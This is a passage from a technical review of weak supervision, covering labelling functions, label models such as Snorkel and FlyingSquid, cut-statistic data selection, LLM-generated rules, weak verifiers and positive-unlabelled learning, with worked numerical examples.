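The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer reads mainly the first half of each answer and the other mainly the second half, they will find few of the same flaws, even if together they find nearly all of them. Pairing a person with a model may have a similar effect, since *PROBE* (2026) reports that coding agents find different bugs from those a project's maintainers fix. A developer can reduce this error by having both reviewers look for the same kinds of flaws in the same material, and by calculating a separate total for each kind. Neither step helps with a kind of flaw that neither reviewer can see. The developer needs a reviewer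 with different knowledge to find out whether such a kind exists.

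## Labelling with rules instead of votes

Paying people to label items one at a time is expensive, and if the instructions change, the annotators have to start again. A developer can instead write labelling functions, which are rules or small programs that label some items and abstain on the rest. Running a function on a million items costs almost nothing.

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) describes three rules for deciding whether a sentence about a gene and a disease claims that the gene causes the disease.

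- A lookup rule searches for the pair in a database of known relations. It is usually right, but it labels few sentences.
- A heuristic rule relies on something rougher, such as the words between the two names. It labels many more sentences and makes more mistakes.
- A hybrid rule uses both the database and a heuristic.

Suppose the lookup rule labels 500 of 10,000 sentences and the heuristic rule labels 4,000. Of these, 200 sentences get labels from both rules, and the rules disagree on 30 of them. Coverage is then 5% for the lookup rule, 40% for the heuristic rule, and 43% for the two together. Overlap, the share of items with labels from at least two rules, is 2%. Conflict, the share of items on which rules disagree, is 0.3%.

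The annotator who flags 68 of 1,000 answers also works like a precise, low-coverage rule if the developer treats unflagged answers as abstentions.

Rules can do checks that people are bad at, such as recalculating every sum in a long answer. But someone has to think of each check, so a type of flaw that nobody has noticed won't have a rule.

### From rules to a trained classifier

Data programming, which Ratner and colleagues proposed in 2016, has three steps. First, each rule labels an item or abstains. Next, a label model estimates each rule's accuracy from these outputs alone and uses it to calculate how probable each label is. Finally, the developer trains an ordinary classifier on those probabilities.

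In the simplest label model, the two labels are equally common and the rules vote independently once the true label is given. Rule i labels an item with probability β_i, and its label is right with probability α_i. If the true label is y, the probability of all the votes is a product with one factor per rule:

- β_i α_i if rule i votes for y
- β_i (1 − α_i) if it votes for the other label
- 1 − β_i if it abstains

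The label model estimates α and β by maximising the likelihood of the votes, as in the Dawid-Skene model. An abstention is equally likely under both labels, so it doesn't change the odds. If a rule with 90% accuracy votes "causal", one with 70% accuracy votes "not causal" and a third abstains, the odds of "causal" are (0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7) = 3.9, or a probability of 79%.

The classifier then trains on both possible labels, weighted by their probabilities:

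loss = 0.79 × (loss if the label is "causal") + 0.21 × (loss if the label is "not causal")

This pushes its prediction for the sentence towards 79% instead of towards certainty.

Ratner and colleagues proved that, with a fixed number of rules, the classifier can improve as quickly from extra unlabelled items as it would from extra hand-labelled ones. One condition is that an item's features add no information about its true label beyond what the rules' votes provide. Real rules often violate this condition. A rule that labels every review containing "good" as positive is wrong about most reviews containing "not good", so the word "not" adds information. That error is systematic, and a classifier trained on the rule's labels will learn it.

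In tests on three sets of texts, from genomics, drug research and the news, data programming scored an average of 2.34 F1 points higher than an earlier method that takes its labels from existing databases.

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) turned the method into software called Snorkel. In their user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster by writing rules than by labelling data by hand, and the models performed on average 45.5% better than those built from seven hours of hand labelling. On larger projects, performance was within an average of 3.6% of that of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets. Because the rule writers in the user study were experts, these results don't show that untrained people can write good rules.

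### Working out accuracy from agreement

A label model can estimate three rules' accuracies from their votes much as it does for three annotators, and the calculation is simpler when each rule has a single accuracy. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the rules' accuracies, and assume that each is the same for both true labels and that the rules' errors are independent. Rules 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

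A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Now let m = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a rule that guesses and 1 for a perfect rule. The equation becomes

2A₁₂ − 1 = m₁m₂

The other two pairs give m₁m₃ and m₂m₃, which the developer can combine in the same way as for the three annotators:

m₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the items they both label, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so m₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Then m₁ is 0.8, and the first rule is 90% accurate. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two rules, so they are 80% and 70% accurate. As with annotators, the developer has to assume that the rules are better than guessing, because m₁ = −0.8 also solves the equation.

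FlyingSquid, a label model from 2020, is built on such triplets. The calculation is quick, but it needs enough items that the rules label in common. If rules 1 and 3 each cover a random 5% of 10,000 items, they have only about 25 items in common, and the standard error of their agreement rate is about 9 percentage points. Measuring their agreement as 75% instead of 66% would raise the first rule's estimated accuracy from 90% to 100%.

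### Abstentions and copies

Ratner and colleagues note that, when the rules are independent, their model is equivalent to the basic model for annotators. But the data differs, because a crowd consists of many people who each label a few items, while a developer usually has a few rules that each label many. Having many labels from each rule makes its accuracy easier to estimate, but adding more items doesn't add votes per item. A rule also makes the same mistake every time, whereas a person may get a similar item right the next time.

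Rules are especially likely to duplicate one another, because people who find a good keyword tend to write several variations on it. Suppose three rules are each right 70% of the time, rules 2 and 3 always give the same label, and rule 1 agrees with them on 58% of items. The triplet formula then estimates an accuracy of 100% for rules 2 and 3 and 58% for rule 1, although all three are equally accurate.

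The 2016 version of data programming lets users declare such dependencies. They can mark two rules as similar, mutually exclusive, or reinforcing each other. They can also mark one rule as fixing another, as when a rule for "not good" corrects the rule for "good". The label model then estimates the strength of each declared dependency, but it can't account for ones the user overlooks unless it also searches for them.

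Abstentions cause a different problem when all the rules can vote only one way. If three rules either vote "flawed" or abstain, any two that vote on the same answer will agree. The agreement rates are then all 100%, and so are the estimated accuracies, no matter how many sound answers the rules flag. To estimate accuracy from agreement, the developer has to count each abstention as a vote for "sound" or add rules that can vote "sound". Counting abstentions as votes also requires separate accuracies for flawed and sound answers, as with the annotators who miss most flaws.

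### Items that no rule covers

A developer could use the label model's labels directly, but a classifier trained on them can also label items on which every rule abstains.

This works when the classifier can use features that the rules ignore. Suppose one rule labels reviews containing "good" as positive and another labels those containing "bad" as negative. Many of the reviews with "good" also contain "delicious" or "we'll be back", so the classifier can learn that these suggest a positive review. It can then label a review that contains neither keyword.

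But every training review contains "good" or "bad", so the classifier can also fit its training labels perfectly by checking only for those words. If it does, it has learned only the rules and will do no better than guessing on reviews that contain neither word.

The classifier cannot take this shortcut if it and the rules use different information. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, give the example of medical images, where the rules use the radiologist's notes and the classifier uses only the X-ray. If, among images with the same true diagnosis, the rules' errors are also unrelated to what the image shows, the classifier's training labels contain only random errors. For ordinary text, where the rules and the classifier use the same words, they wrote that theory did not yet explain why classifiers do well on items that no rule covers.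 Later work on coverage expansion addresses this gap. Lang and colleagues recommend testing the classifier against true labels from the whole range of items, including those no rule covers.

### Training on fewer, cleaner labels

Until 2022, weak supervision systems usually trained the classifier on every item that at least one rule had labelled. Lang and colleagues showed that removing the items most likely to have wrong labels before training often gives better results. They identified these items with the cut statistic, which measures how often an item's label differs from those of similar items.

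A pretrained language model first converts each item into a vector, and the developer links each item to its 20 nearest neighbours. A link is "cut" if the two items have different labels. Each link has a weight of w = 1/(1 + distance), so closer neighbours count for more. For each item, the developer adds up the weights of its cut links to get J, and compares J with the value expected if labels were random:

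Z = (J − μ) / σ, with μ = (1 − P) Σ w and σ² = P(1 − P) Σ w²

P is the share of all items that have the same label as this one. Suppose half the labels are positive, and an item has 20 equally close neighbours. If the labels were random, about 10 of its links to them would be cut, with a standard deviation of 2.2. An item with only 2 cut links has a Z of −3.6, so its label is probably right. An item with 12 cut links has a Z of 0.9. The developer ranks the items by Z and keeps, say, the lowest 60%.

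Lang and colleagues tested this on 70 combinations of seven text datasets, five label models and two classifiers. Selection improved accuracy in 61 of them, and the average gain was 3.65 points. The largest gain was 19 points, from 72.0% to 91.1%, on a task that involved identifying how two things in a sentence are related. Selection made little difference on news topics.

The result depends on how similarity is measured. On film reviews, selection with a general-purpose language model raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.9%. Finding the neighbours with a model already trained to recognise sentiment in other reviews raised it to 87.2%.

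Their theory describes the trade-off for cases like the X-rays. The bound on the classifier's extra error is proportional to

1 / ((1 − α − γ) √n)

where n is the number of training items, α is the share of "positive" labels that are wrong, and γ is the share of "negative" labels that are wrong. With all the items and 20% of each label wrong, the first factor is 1/0.6 = 1.67. Keeping 60% of the items and halving the error rates gives 1/0.8 × 1/√0.6 = 1.61, which is slightly better. Discarding 40% of the data therefore pays off here only if it lowers the error rates from 20% to about 11% or less, which means removing at least about two thirds of the wrong labels.

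The cut statistic is good at finding isolated errors, but if a rule mislabels a whole type of item, neighbouring items will all have the same wrong label and will look reliable. Correcting labels to match the neighbours' majority would not help either, and it mostly failed to improve the training data in Lang and colleagues' tests.

### Rules written by language models

Writing good rules takes a lot of effort. According to *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023), earlier systems tried to reduce that effort by learning simple rules from a small labelled dataset or by asking users to approve suggested rules. *DALL* (2026) lets users and language models define rules by filling in a specification instead of writing code, and uses active learning to refine the labels.

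*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents Expona, a system that generates three types of rules. A language model writes the first type, which are keyword rules. The other two types are small classifiers trained on word frequencies or on vectors from a language model, and they abstain when unsure. Expona uses a small labelled sample to train the classifiers and to discard inaccurate rules.

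On eleven text datasets, Expona's rules covered an average of 98.9% of items. For a collection of medical papers, an older system, DataSculpt, generated 6,241 rules and Expona generated 772, but DataSculpt's classifier had an F1 of 68.5, compared with 80.6 for Expona's. On a dataset of user requests, increasing the number of Expona's rules of each type from 20 to 40 raised coverage but made the labels worse.

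When Lam and colleagues let the rules abstain, the classifier's F1 rose on all three datasets they tested, from 78.2 to 87.0 for spam in YouTube comments, from 79.6 to 82.7 for news topics, and from 59.6 to 61.7 for financial texts.

They also compared label models on the same rules. These are the F1 scores of the resulting classifiers:

| Label model | Film reviews | Financial texts | User requests |
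|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 75.6 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| Dawid-Skene | 74.8 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| FlyingSquid | 75.5 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| Snorkel | 75.2 | 60.2 | 60.7 |

Estimating the rules' accuracies helps on only one of the three datasets. Lam and colleagues attribute FlyingSquid's poor results to its assumption that rules are independent. The Dawid-Skene model makes the same assumption and does much better, so this can't be the whole explanation.

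Expona costs between half a cent and 13 cents per 1,000 items. However, Lam and colleagues did not compare it with having a language model label every item directly, which is now the obvious alternative. Keyword rules still have an advantage, because a person can read one, see why it is wrong and correct every label it produced.

### Training on a small clean sample instead

Much of the research on weak supervision uses true labels to choose settings. Lang and colleagues point out that the datasets in their main tests average more than 2,500 labelled items for this, which "partially defeats the purpose of weak supervision". A developer with that many labels could train on them instead.

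Zhu, Shen and colleagues made this criticism in *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), where they argued that much of the advantage disappears if the developer trains directly on even a small clean sample. Zhang, Cai and colleagues replied in *Stronger Than You Think* (2024) with a benchmark of more realistic tasks and found weak supervision more useful on them.

Lam and colleagues' results give some support to each side. They trained a simple classifier on only the small labelled sample, which contained 18 to 1,800 items. The classifier beat Alchemist, an earlier system in which a language model writes the rules, on seven of the eleven datasets. It tied with Expona on the medical papers and did worse on the other ten datasets, but Expona's median advantage over all eleven was only 2.2 points.

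The two large gains were on YouTube comments, from 71.3 to 87.0 with 18 labelled items, and on financial texts, from 50.4 to 61.7 with 87 labelled items. Rules seem most useful when the clean sample is very small, though a small sample didn't guarantee a large gain. With 77 labelled text messages, the spam classifier trained on the sample alone scored 96.2, and Expona added 1.4 points. A developer should therefore train on the clean sample alone first, then check whether adding the rules improves the score.

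A developer can also use the sample to measure the rules' error rates, instead of inferring them from agreement, and to choose how much data to keep with the cut statistic. Lang and colleagues found that 100 labelled items were enough for that choice.

Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, do this with 100 labelled items. Their method considers every set of label probabilities consistent with the rules' measured error rates, abstentions and disagreements. For any group of items, it reports the lowest and highest possible share of each label. It doesn't assume that the rules are independent.

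For example, suppose a single rule labels 1,000 answers, 200 of them as "flawed", and its overall error rate is between 10% and 14%. Its errors, up to 140 of them, could all be among those 200 answers or among the other 800, so the share of the 200 that are really flawed could be anything from 30% to 100%. More rules and more information about their errors narrow this interval, but Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge that it remains wide for small groups or when there are few rules.

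The method also gives each item a single probability, chosen to minimise the worst-case error. These probabilities had a lower calibration error than Snorkel's on six of eight datasets, averaging 0.18 compared with 0.26. Snorkel did not have the 100 labelled items, so part of the improvement may come from them.

### Checking benchmarks and choosing answers

Label models can also combine judgements about whether an existing label is correct. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find errors in benchmarks that test whether a model can turn a question into a database query. Each task has a reference query, and the benchmark marks a model wrong if its query returns a different result.

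The researchers had four language models write their own queries for each task. They then applied 44 rules to decide whether the reference query was correct. Some rules compare the queries' results, some compare their structure, and others check for mismatches with the question, such as a "how many" question whose query doesn't count anything. Snorkel's label model combined the rules' votes, and the 500 tasks with the most confident labels became training data for small models that predict when to trust each language model.

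People had checked 298 tasks by hand, including 200 chosen at random. The table shows F1 scores for finding the wrong reference queries.

| Method | All 298 tasks | 200 random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the four models | 89.0 | 78.4 |
| Label model alone | 89.0 | 80.3 |
| Full system | 91.9 | 85.5 |
| Full system, with the tested tasks kept out of training | 89.6 | 82.2 |

The label model alone adds little, and most of the improvement comes from training on its confident labels. The last row is the fairer estimate for new tasks, and it shows almost no advantage over majority vote on the full set.

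Rules that use the same type of evidence had an average correlation of 0.567, compared with 0.081 for rules that use different types. Zhou and colleagues see the low correlation as a sign that the types complement each other. It could also mean that some rules are weak, because accurate rules should agree. If both labels are equally common, two independent rules that are each right 80% of the time have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. We would expect a correlation of 0.081 if each rule were right only about 64% of the time.

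Zhou and colleagues estimate that 37% of the reference queries in the November 2025 version of BIRD, a widely used benchmark, are wrong, and 27% of those in another, Spider. To get these figures, they corrected the share of tasks that the system flagged, using its recall r and the share f of sound tasks that it flagged in a hand-checked sample:

share of flawed tasks = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

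For Spider, the system flagged 31.4% of tasks, with a recall of 93% and a false positive rate (f) of 9%, so the formula gives 27% as the share of tasks that are flawed. The same formula works for a person's flags. For the annotator who flags 6.8% of answers, with a recall of 30% and an f of 1%, it gives (0.068 − 0.01)/(0.30 − 0.01) = 20% as the share of answers that are flawed.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applies weak supervision to choosing the best of a model's answers. A language model writes 100 answers to each question, and often at least one is correct. The paper's system, Weaver, tries to pick out a correct answer using 33 reward models and language-model judges as imperfect verifiers.

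Weaver converts the verifiers' scores into yes-or-no votes and drops verifiers that look uninformative. It estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often pairs of them vote the same way, much like the three-rule calculation. Each verifier has separate accuracy rates for correct and incorrect answers, so Weaver also needs the overall share of correct answers, which it estimates from a labelled sample of 1% of the questions. It then picks the answer most likely to be correct.

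On four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B had these average scores:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

Weaver thus closes about four fifths of the gap between picking the most common answer and choosing perfectly. Here a small clean sample was no substitute for weak supervision. When the researchers learned the verifiers' weights directly from labels, accuracy was on average 20.1% lower with 1% of the questions labelled than with all of them labelled. But that 1% was only about five to ten questions, which is very few for weighting 33 verifiers.

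Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a model with only 400 million parameters on Weaver's probabilities. It kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation to check answers.

In some experiments, the researchers fit separate label models to easy and hard questions, which they sorted by the observed share of correct answers. A developer without an answer key would have to estimate that share. Weaver also does poorly on very hard problems, such as those from a 2024 mathematics competition for AI, where few of the 100 answers are correct. Adding verifiers helps less and less, which the researchers attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard problems.

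## Training a classifier on precise but incomplete labels

The annotator who flags 68 of 1,000 answers leaves 932 unflagged, and 140 of those are flawed. A developer training a flaw detector on these labels has to decide how to treat the 932 unflagged answers.

If the developer drops the answers that the annotator didn't flag, only examples labelled "flawed" remain, and a classifier can fit those by calling everything flawed. Treating the unflagged answers as sound mislabels the 140 flawed ones among them. The developer can also treat the unflagged answers as an unlabelled mixture of flawed and sound answers, and use a training method designed for such mixtures. Which choice works depends on why the annotator missed the 140 flaws.

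### When the misses are random

Suppose the annotator is the inattentive one, who misses 70% of flaws regardless of type and flags 1% of sound answers. Let η(x) be the true chance that an answer with features x is flawed, r the annotator's recall, and f the share of sound answers that the annotator flags. Then

P(flag | x) = r η(x) + f (1 − η(x)) = f + (r − f) η(x) = 0.01 + 0.29 η(x)

If the developer treats unflagged answers as sound, the classifier learns to predict this chance of a flag.

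| True chance of a flaw | Predicted chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 15.5% |
| 80% | 24.2% |
| 100% | 30% |

The classifier flags nothing at the usual cut-off of 50%, because its predictions never exceed 30%. Only the cut-off needs to change. An answer is more likely flawed than sound when η(x) is above 0.5, which corresponds to a prediction above 15.5%. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved that this adjustment works for any random errors whose rates depend only on the true label, as long as r is greater than f. In the notation used here, their cut-off is (r + f)/2, halfway between the lowest and highest possible predictions.

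The ranking of answers needs no adjustment. Since r − f is positive, the answer with the higher chance of a flaw has the higher chance of a flag. A developer who only wants to send an expert the 50 answers most likely to be flawed can use the classifier without knowing r or f.

A flexible classifier learns to make these predictions when it has plenty of data. A large network trained for too long can instead memorise which answers were flagged, and its predictions on the training data then approach 0 and 1. The developer should therefore check the range of predictions on held-out answers.

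Natarajan and colleagues also give two ways to correct for the errors during training. One is to give mistakes on flagged answers more weight. With a cut-off of 0.155, the weights are 0.845 for flagged answers and 0.155 for unflagged ones, so a mistake on a flagged answer counts about 5.5 times as much. The other is to replace the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, with a corrected version. If L(flawed) and L(sound) are the losses an answer would have with each label, the corrected losses are

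flagged answer: [(1 − f) L(flawed) − (1 − r) L(sound)] / (r − f) = 3.41 L(flawed) − 2.41 L(sound)

unflagged answer: [r L(sound) − f L(flawed)] / (r − f) = 1.03 L(sound) − 0.03 L(flawed)

A flawed answer gets a flag 30% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.3 times the first line plus 0.7 times the second, which equals L(flawed). The same calculation for a sound answer gives L(sound). So, on average, training with the corrected loss is the same as training on true labels.

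### Testing the classifier against the flags

A developer without true labels may have to test the classifier on more flags from the same annotator. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, showed which scores remain useful when the errors are random. One is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen flawed answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. If the developer compares flagged with unflagged answers instead,

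measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

where a is the share of flagged answers that are sound (12% in the example) and b is the share of unflagged answers that are flawed (15%). A perfect classifier has a measured AUC of only 0.87, and one with a true AUC of 0.80 has a measured AUC of 0.72. The measured values are too low, but they put classifiers in the right order.

The same is true of balanced error, the average of the share of flawed answers that the classifier misses and the share of sound answers that it flags. To minimise it, the developer sets the cut-off at the overall share of flagged answers, 6.8%, which requires no estimate of r or f. The classifier then flags every answer with more than a 20% chance of a flaw, which suits a developer who minds missed flaws more than false flags. Menon and colleagues found that balanced error is essentially the only error measure that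 a developer can minimise without knowing the error rates, which are needed for ordinary accuracy.

Those rates can come from an audit, but Menon and colleagues also estimate them from the classifier's predictions. If some answers are certainly flawed and others certainly sound, the highest prediction equals r and the lowest equals f. This requires a classifier flexible enough to learn the true chance that an answer is flagged, because a simple linear classifier can produce predictions close to 100% whatever the recall. Since a single extreme prediction is unreliable, they suggest using a high and a low percentile of the predictions instead.

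The researchers tested this by flipping labels at random in standard datasets. With 20% of one label and 40% of the other flipped, a spam filter's error rate rose from 6.5% to 10.8% when they estimated the flip rates this way, and to 10.3% when they used the true rates. For handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 3.6% to 4.1% with either set of rates. These results show that the method works when label errors are random, as they were in these tests.

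### What low recall costs

Even with the right cut-off, flags carry less information than true labels. Suppose half the answers of a certain type are flawed, and the developer wants to estimate that share. With 100 true labels, the standard error is 5 percentage points. If the annotator reads 100 answers instead, the flag rate is 15.5%, with a standard error of 3.6 points. Recovering the share of flawed answers requires dividing by 0.29, which raises the standard error to 12.5 points. The annotator would have to read about 620 answers to bring it down to 5 points.

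*A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) gives bounds for learning in general. Random errors in the labels don't change the rate at which a classifier's error falls as data grows, but they increase the amount of data needed to reach a given error. For this annotator, the paper's lower bound implies that training needs 1/(r − f), or 3.4, times as many labels as it would with true labels, and its upper bound implies about 12 times as many.

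The bounds also suggest how to spend a labelling budget. If an expert is always right, the expert's labels are the better purchase when they cost up to 3.4 times as much per answer as the annotator's. Above 12 times, the annotator's labels are the better purchase, and between those prices the theory doesn't show which is better. These are worst-case figures, and they apply only when the annotator's misses are random.

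### Learning from flagged and unlabelled answers

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier on confirmed examples of one class and a pool of unlabelled items. Flags with a precision of 88% don't quite qualify as confirmed examples because some are wrong, but an expert can check all 68 with little effort, confirm 60 and return the other eight to the pool.

The standard assumption is that the confirmed examples were "selected completely at random", which here means that every flawed answer had the same chance of getting a flag. With no false flags left, the earlier formula becomes

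P(flag | x) = r η(x)

so the developer can divide the predicted chance of a flag by r to get the chance of a flaw.

In 2008, Elkan and Noto proposed a simple way to estimate r. The developer trains a classifier to tell flagged from unflagged answers, applies it to confirmed flaws held out of training, and averages the predictions. If every answer that resembles a confirmed flaw is flawed, η(x) is 1 for all of them and the average is r.

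The estimate is too low if the features leave some doubt about which answers are flawed. Suppose half of the flaws are in types of answer that are always flawed, and the other half are in types that are flawed half the time. The predictions for confirmed flaws are 30% and 15%, which average 22.5%. The developer would conclude that there are 60/0.225 = 267 flaws, when there are 200. Using the highest prediction instead of the average gives the correct 30%. Menon and colleagues describe their method as a generalisation of Elkan and Noto's.

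#### Measuring error without any confirmed sound answers

PU learning can also estimate a classifier's error directly. Let p be the share of answers that are flawed. Write F(flawed) for the average loss on flawed answers when their label is "flawed", and F(sound) for their average loss if the label were "sound". S(sound) is the average loss on sound answers with the label "sound". The quantity to minimise is

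R = p F(flawed) + (1 − p) S(sound)

The developer has no confirmed sound answers from which to calculate S(sound), but can label every answer "sound" and calculate the average loss, A(sound). Since A(sound) = p F(sound) + (1 − p) S(sound), subtracting the flawed answers' part leaves what is missing:

R = p F(flawed) + A(sound) − p F(sound)

Suppose a classifier flags 250 of the 1,000 answers, including 54 of the 60 confirmed flaws, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. Then F(flawed) is 0.1, F(sound) is 0.9 and A(sound) is 0.25. With p = 0.2, R = 0.02 + 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.09, an error rate of 9%. This rate is correct if the classifier catches 180 of the 200 flaws and wrongly flags 70 sound answers.

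This formula requires the unlabelled answers to be a sample of all answers, including flawed ones that got a flag. A developer can easily use only the answers left over after flagging, which contain too few flaws. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) derives the resulting bias. In the example, 14.9% of the 940 leftover answers are flawed, and the formula would give an error rate of 4.9% instead of 9%. The developer can avoid this mistake by including the 60 confirmed flaws when calculating A(sound).

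The formula can also fail badly in training because it subtracts a term. Suppose a large network memorises the 60 confirmed flaws and flags nothing else. F(flawed) is then 0, F(sound) is 1 and A(sound) is 0.06, so R = 0.06 − 0.20 = −0.14. An error rate can't be negative, but a network trained to minimise R would still move towards this result.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, fixed this by noting that A(sound) − p F(sound) stands for the loss on sound answers, which can't be negative:

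R = p F(flawed) + max(0, A(sound) − p F(sound))

Whenever this part falls too far below zero on a batch of training data, their algorithm takes a step that raises it, which partly undoes the memorising.

They tested the method on separating even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 digits confirmed as even and 59,900 unlabelled digits. With the original formula, the loss on new digits was low at first but ended up higher than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. With the correction, the loss was the lowest of the three.

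Unlabelled answers can even be worth more than confirmed sound ones. *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* (2016) compares error bounds for the two kinds of training. PU learning has the better bound when

p/√(confirmed flaws) + 1/√(unlabelled answers) < (1 − p)/√(confirmed sound answers)

With 60 confirmed flaws, 1,000 unlabelled answers and p = 0.2, the left side is 0.057. An ordinary classifier with the same 60 flaws would need about 190 confirmed sound answers to match that. This comparison is only rough because it uses bounds instead of actual errors. It also assumes that the developer knows p, and if p is wrong, every estimate of R is wrong.

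### When recall depends on the answer

Real annotators find some flaws more easily than others, so recall depends on the answer's features. With no false flags, the chance of a flag becomes

P(flag | x) = r(x) η(x)

The labels measure only the share of answers that are flawed multiplied by the share of flawed answers the annotator catches. If the annotator flags 12% of chemistry answers, perhaps 12% are flawed and the annotator catches them all. Perhaps 40% are flawed and the annotator catches 30% of those, or all of them are flawed and the annotator catches 12%. More labels from the same annotator would measure the 12% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

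For the same reason, we can't establish from flags alone that recall varies. Any pattern of flag rates could arise if recall were constant and equal to the highest flag rate, and types of answer differed only in how often they were flawed. A test of the constant-recall assumption, such as the one in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024), therefore needs a further assumption about how flawed and sound answers differ.

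The annotator's recall can vary across types of answer without changing the ranking, as long as it is at least as high on types that are flawed more often, because r(x) η(x) then still rises with η(x). The ranking can be wrong when recall is lowest on the types that are flawed most often.

The annotator who cannot follow algebra, and so misses all 140 algebra mistakes, is an extreme case. A classifier trained on this annotator's flags might learn to spot wrong dates and broken sentences perfectly, but it would still give an answer with an algebra mistake the same score as a sound one. Its true AUC would be 0.65, but its AUC measured against the annotator's flags would be 0.94. A perfect classifier, which also detects the algebra mistakes, would have a measured AUC of 0.87, so a developer who relied on the flags would choose the worse classifier.

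Lowering the cut-off doesn't help. An algebra mistake has about a 1% chance of being flagged, the same as a sound answer, so any cut-off low enough to catch the algebra mistakes would flag everything. PU learning doesn't help either, because the 60 confirmed flaws include no algebra mistakes and the formula for R counts the 140 mistakes as sound answers.

### Assumptions and data that help

The developer can make some progress if they know what recall depends on. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) assumes that recall depends on only some of an item's features, and fits the model with an EM algorithm. Suppose recall is 45% on short answers and 15% on long ones but is otherwise constant. A method that assumes a single recall would rank a short answer with a 40% chance of a flaw above a long answer that is certainly flawed,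 because the short answer has an 18% chance of being flagged and the long one has a 15% chance. The developer can fix this by treating the two lengths separately. If both groups contain some answers that are certainly flawed, the highest predicted chance of a flag is 45% for short answers and 15% for long ones, and dividing each group's predictions by its maximum gives the chance of a flaw.

The same approach fails for algebra. The highest predicted chance of a flag among algebra answers is about 1%, and the developer can't tell whether the answers have no flaws or the annotator misses them all.

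If we know the annotator's minimum recall, we can estimate a range for the share of answers that are flawed. For example, if the annotator catches at least 20% of every type of flaw and flags 12% of the answers, then between 12% and 60% of the answers are flawed. But the minimum has to come from evidence other than the flags, and it is zero if the annotator misses some type of flaw entirely.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) uses a second set of unlabelled items. The method learns what sound answers look like from an older batch, then treats answers in a new batch that don't fit as flawed. This can catch types of flaw that appear only in the new batch, provided sound answers look the same in both. They may not if a better model wrote the new batch. Algebra mistakes that went unflagged in the old batch would still pass as sound.

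The most reliable remedy is to have an expert check a few answers on every topic, including topics with no flags. A developer can group the answers by topic without knowing where the flaws are. In the example, 350 answers contain algebra and 140 of those are flawed, so an expert who checks ten of the 350 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. Ten checks are too few to train a classifier on algebra, but finding a mistake shows that unflagged algebra answers can't be assumed to be sound. The developer can then exclude those answers from the "sound" examples or find an annotator who can follow algebra.

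### Labels that rule an answer out

A flag marks an answer as wrong without giving the right one. For multiple-choice questions, researchers call this a complementary label. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using such labels when no single person can answer the question. For example, a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness a patient has.

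In this scheme, each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks them whether the answer is the option in their field. A "yes" gives the true label, and a "no" rules out one option. The random choice makes every wrong option equally likely to be ruled out.

Suppose there are four options and a model avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time. A correct answer always avoids it, while a wrong answer matches it a third of the time. Matching it 10% of the time therefore means being wrong 30% of the time, so the model is 70% accurate. With K options and an avoidance rate of q, the formula is

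accuracy = (K − 1) q − (K − 2)

The estimate is unbiased but noisy. Matching the precision of an estimate from true labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many labels, or about 3.9 times as many in this example. More options and lower accuracy both increase the number of labels needed. Yin and colleagues tested a model on sorting 496 financial reports into 16 industries. They used 15 times as many complementary labels as true ones, but the standard error was still 16 points, compared with 7 for the true labels.

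Combining both kinds of label works better than using either alone. On medical abstracts, adding the complementary labels reduced the standard error from 0.96 to 0.73 points. The researchers also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for ways to organise several calls to a language model. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

Yin and colleagues generated the labels from answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the labels contained no mistakes. The method is sensitive to mistakes. If 5% of the ruled-out options were actually correct, a model with 70% accuracy would match the ruled-out option 13% of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 61%.

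#### What untrained people could rule out

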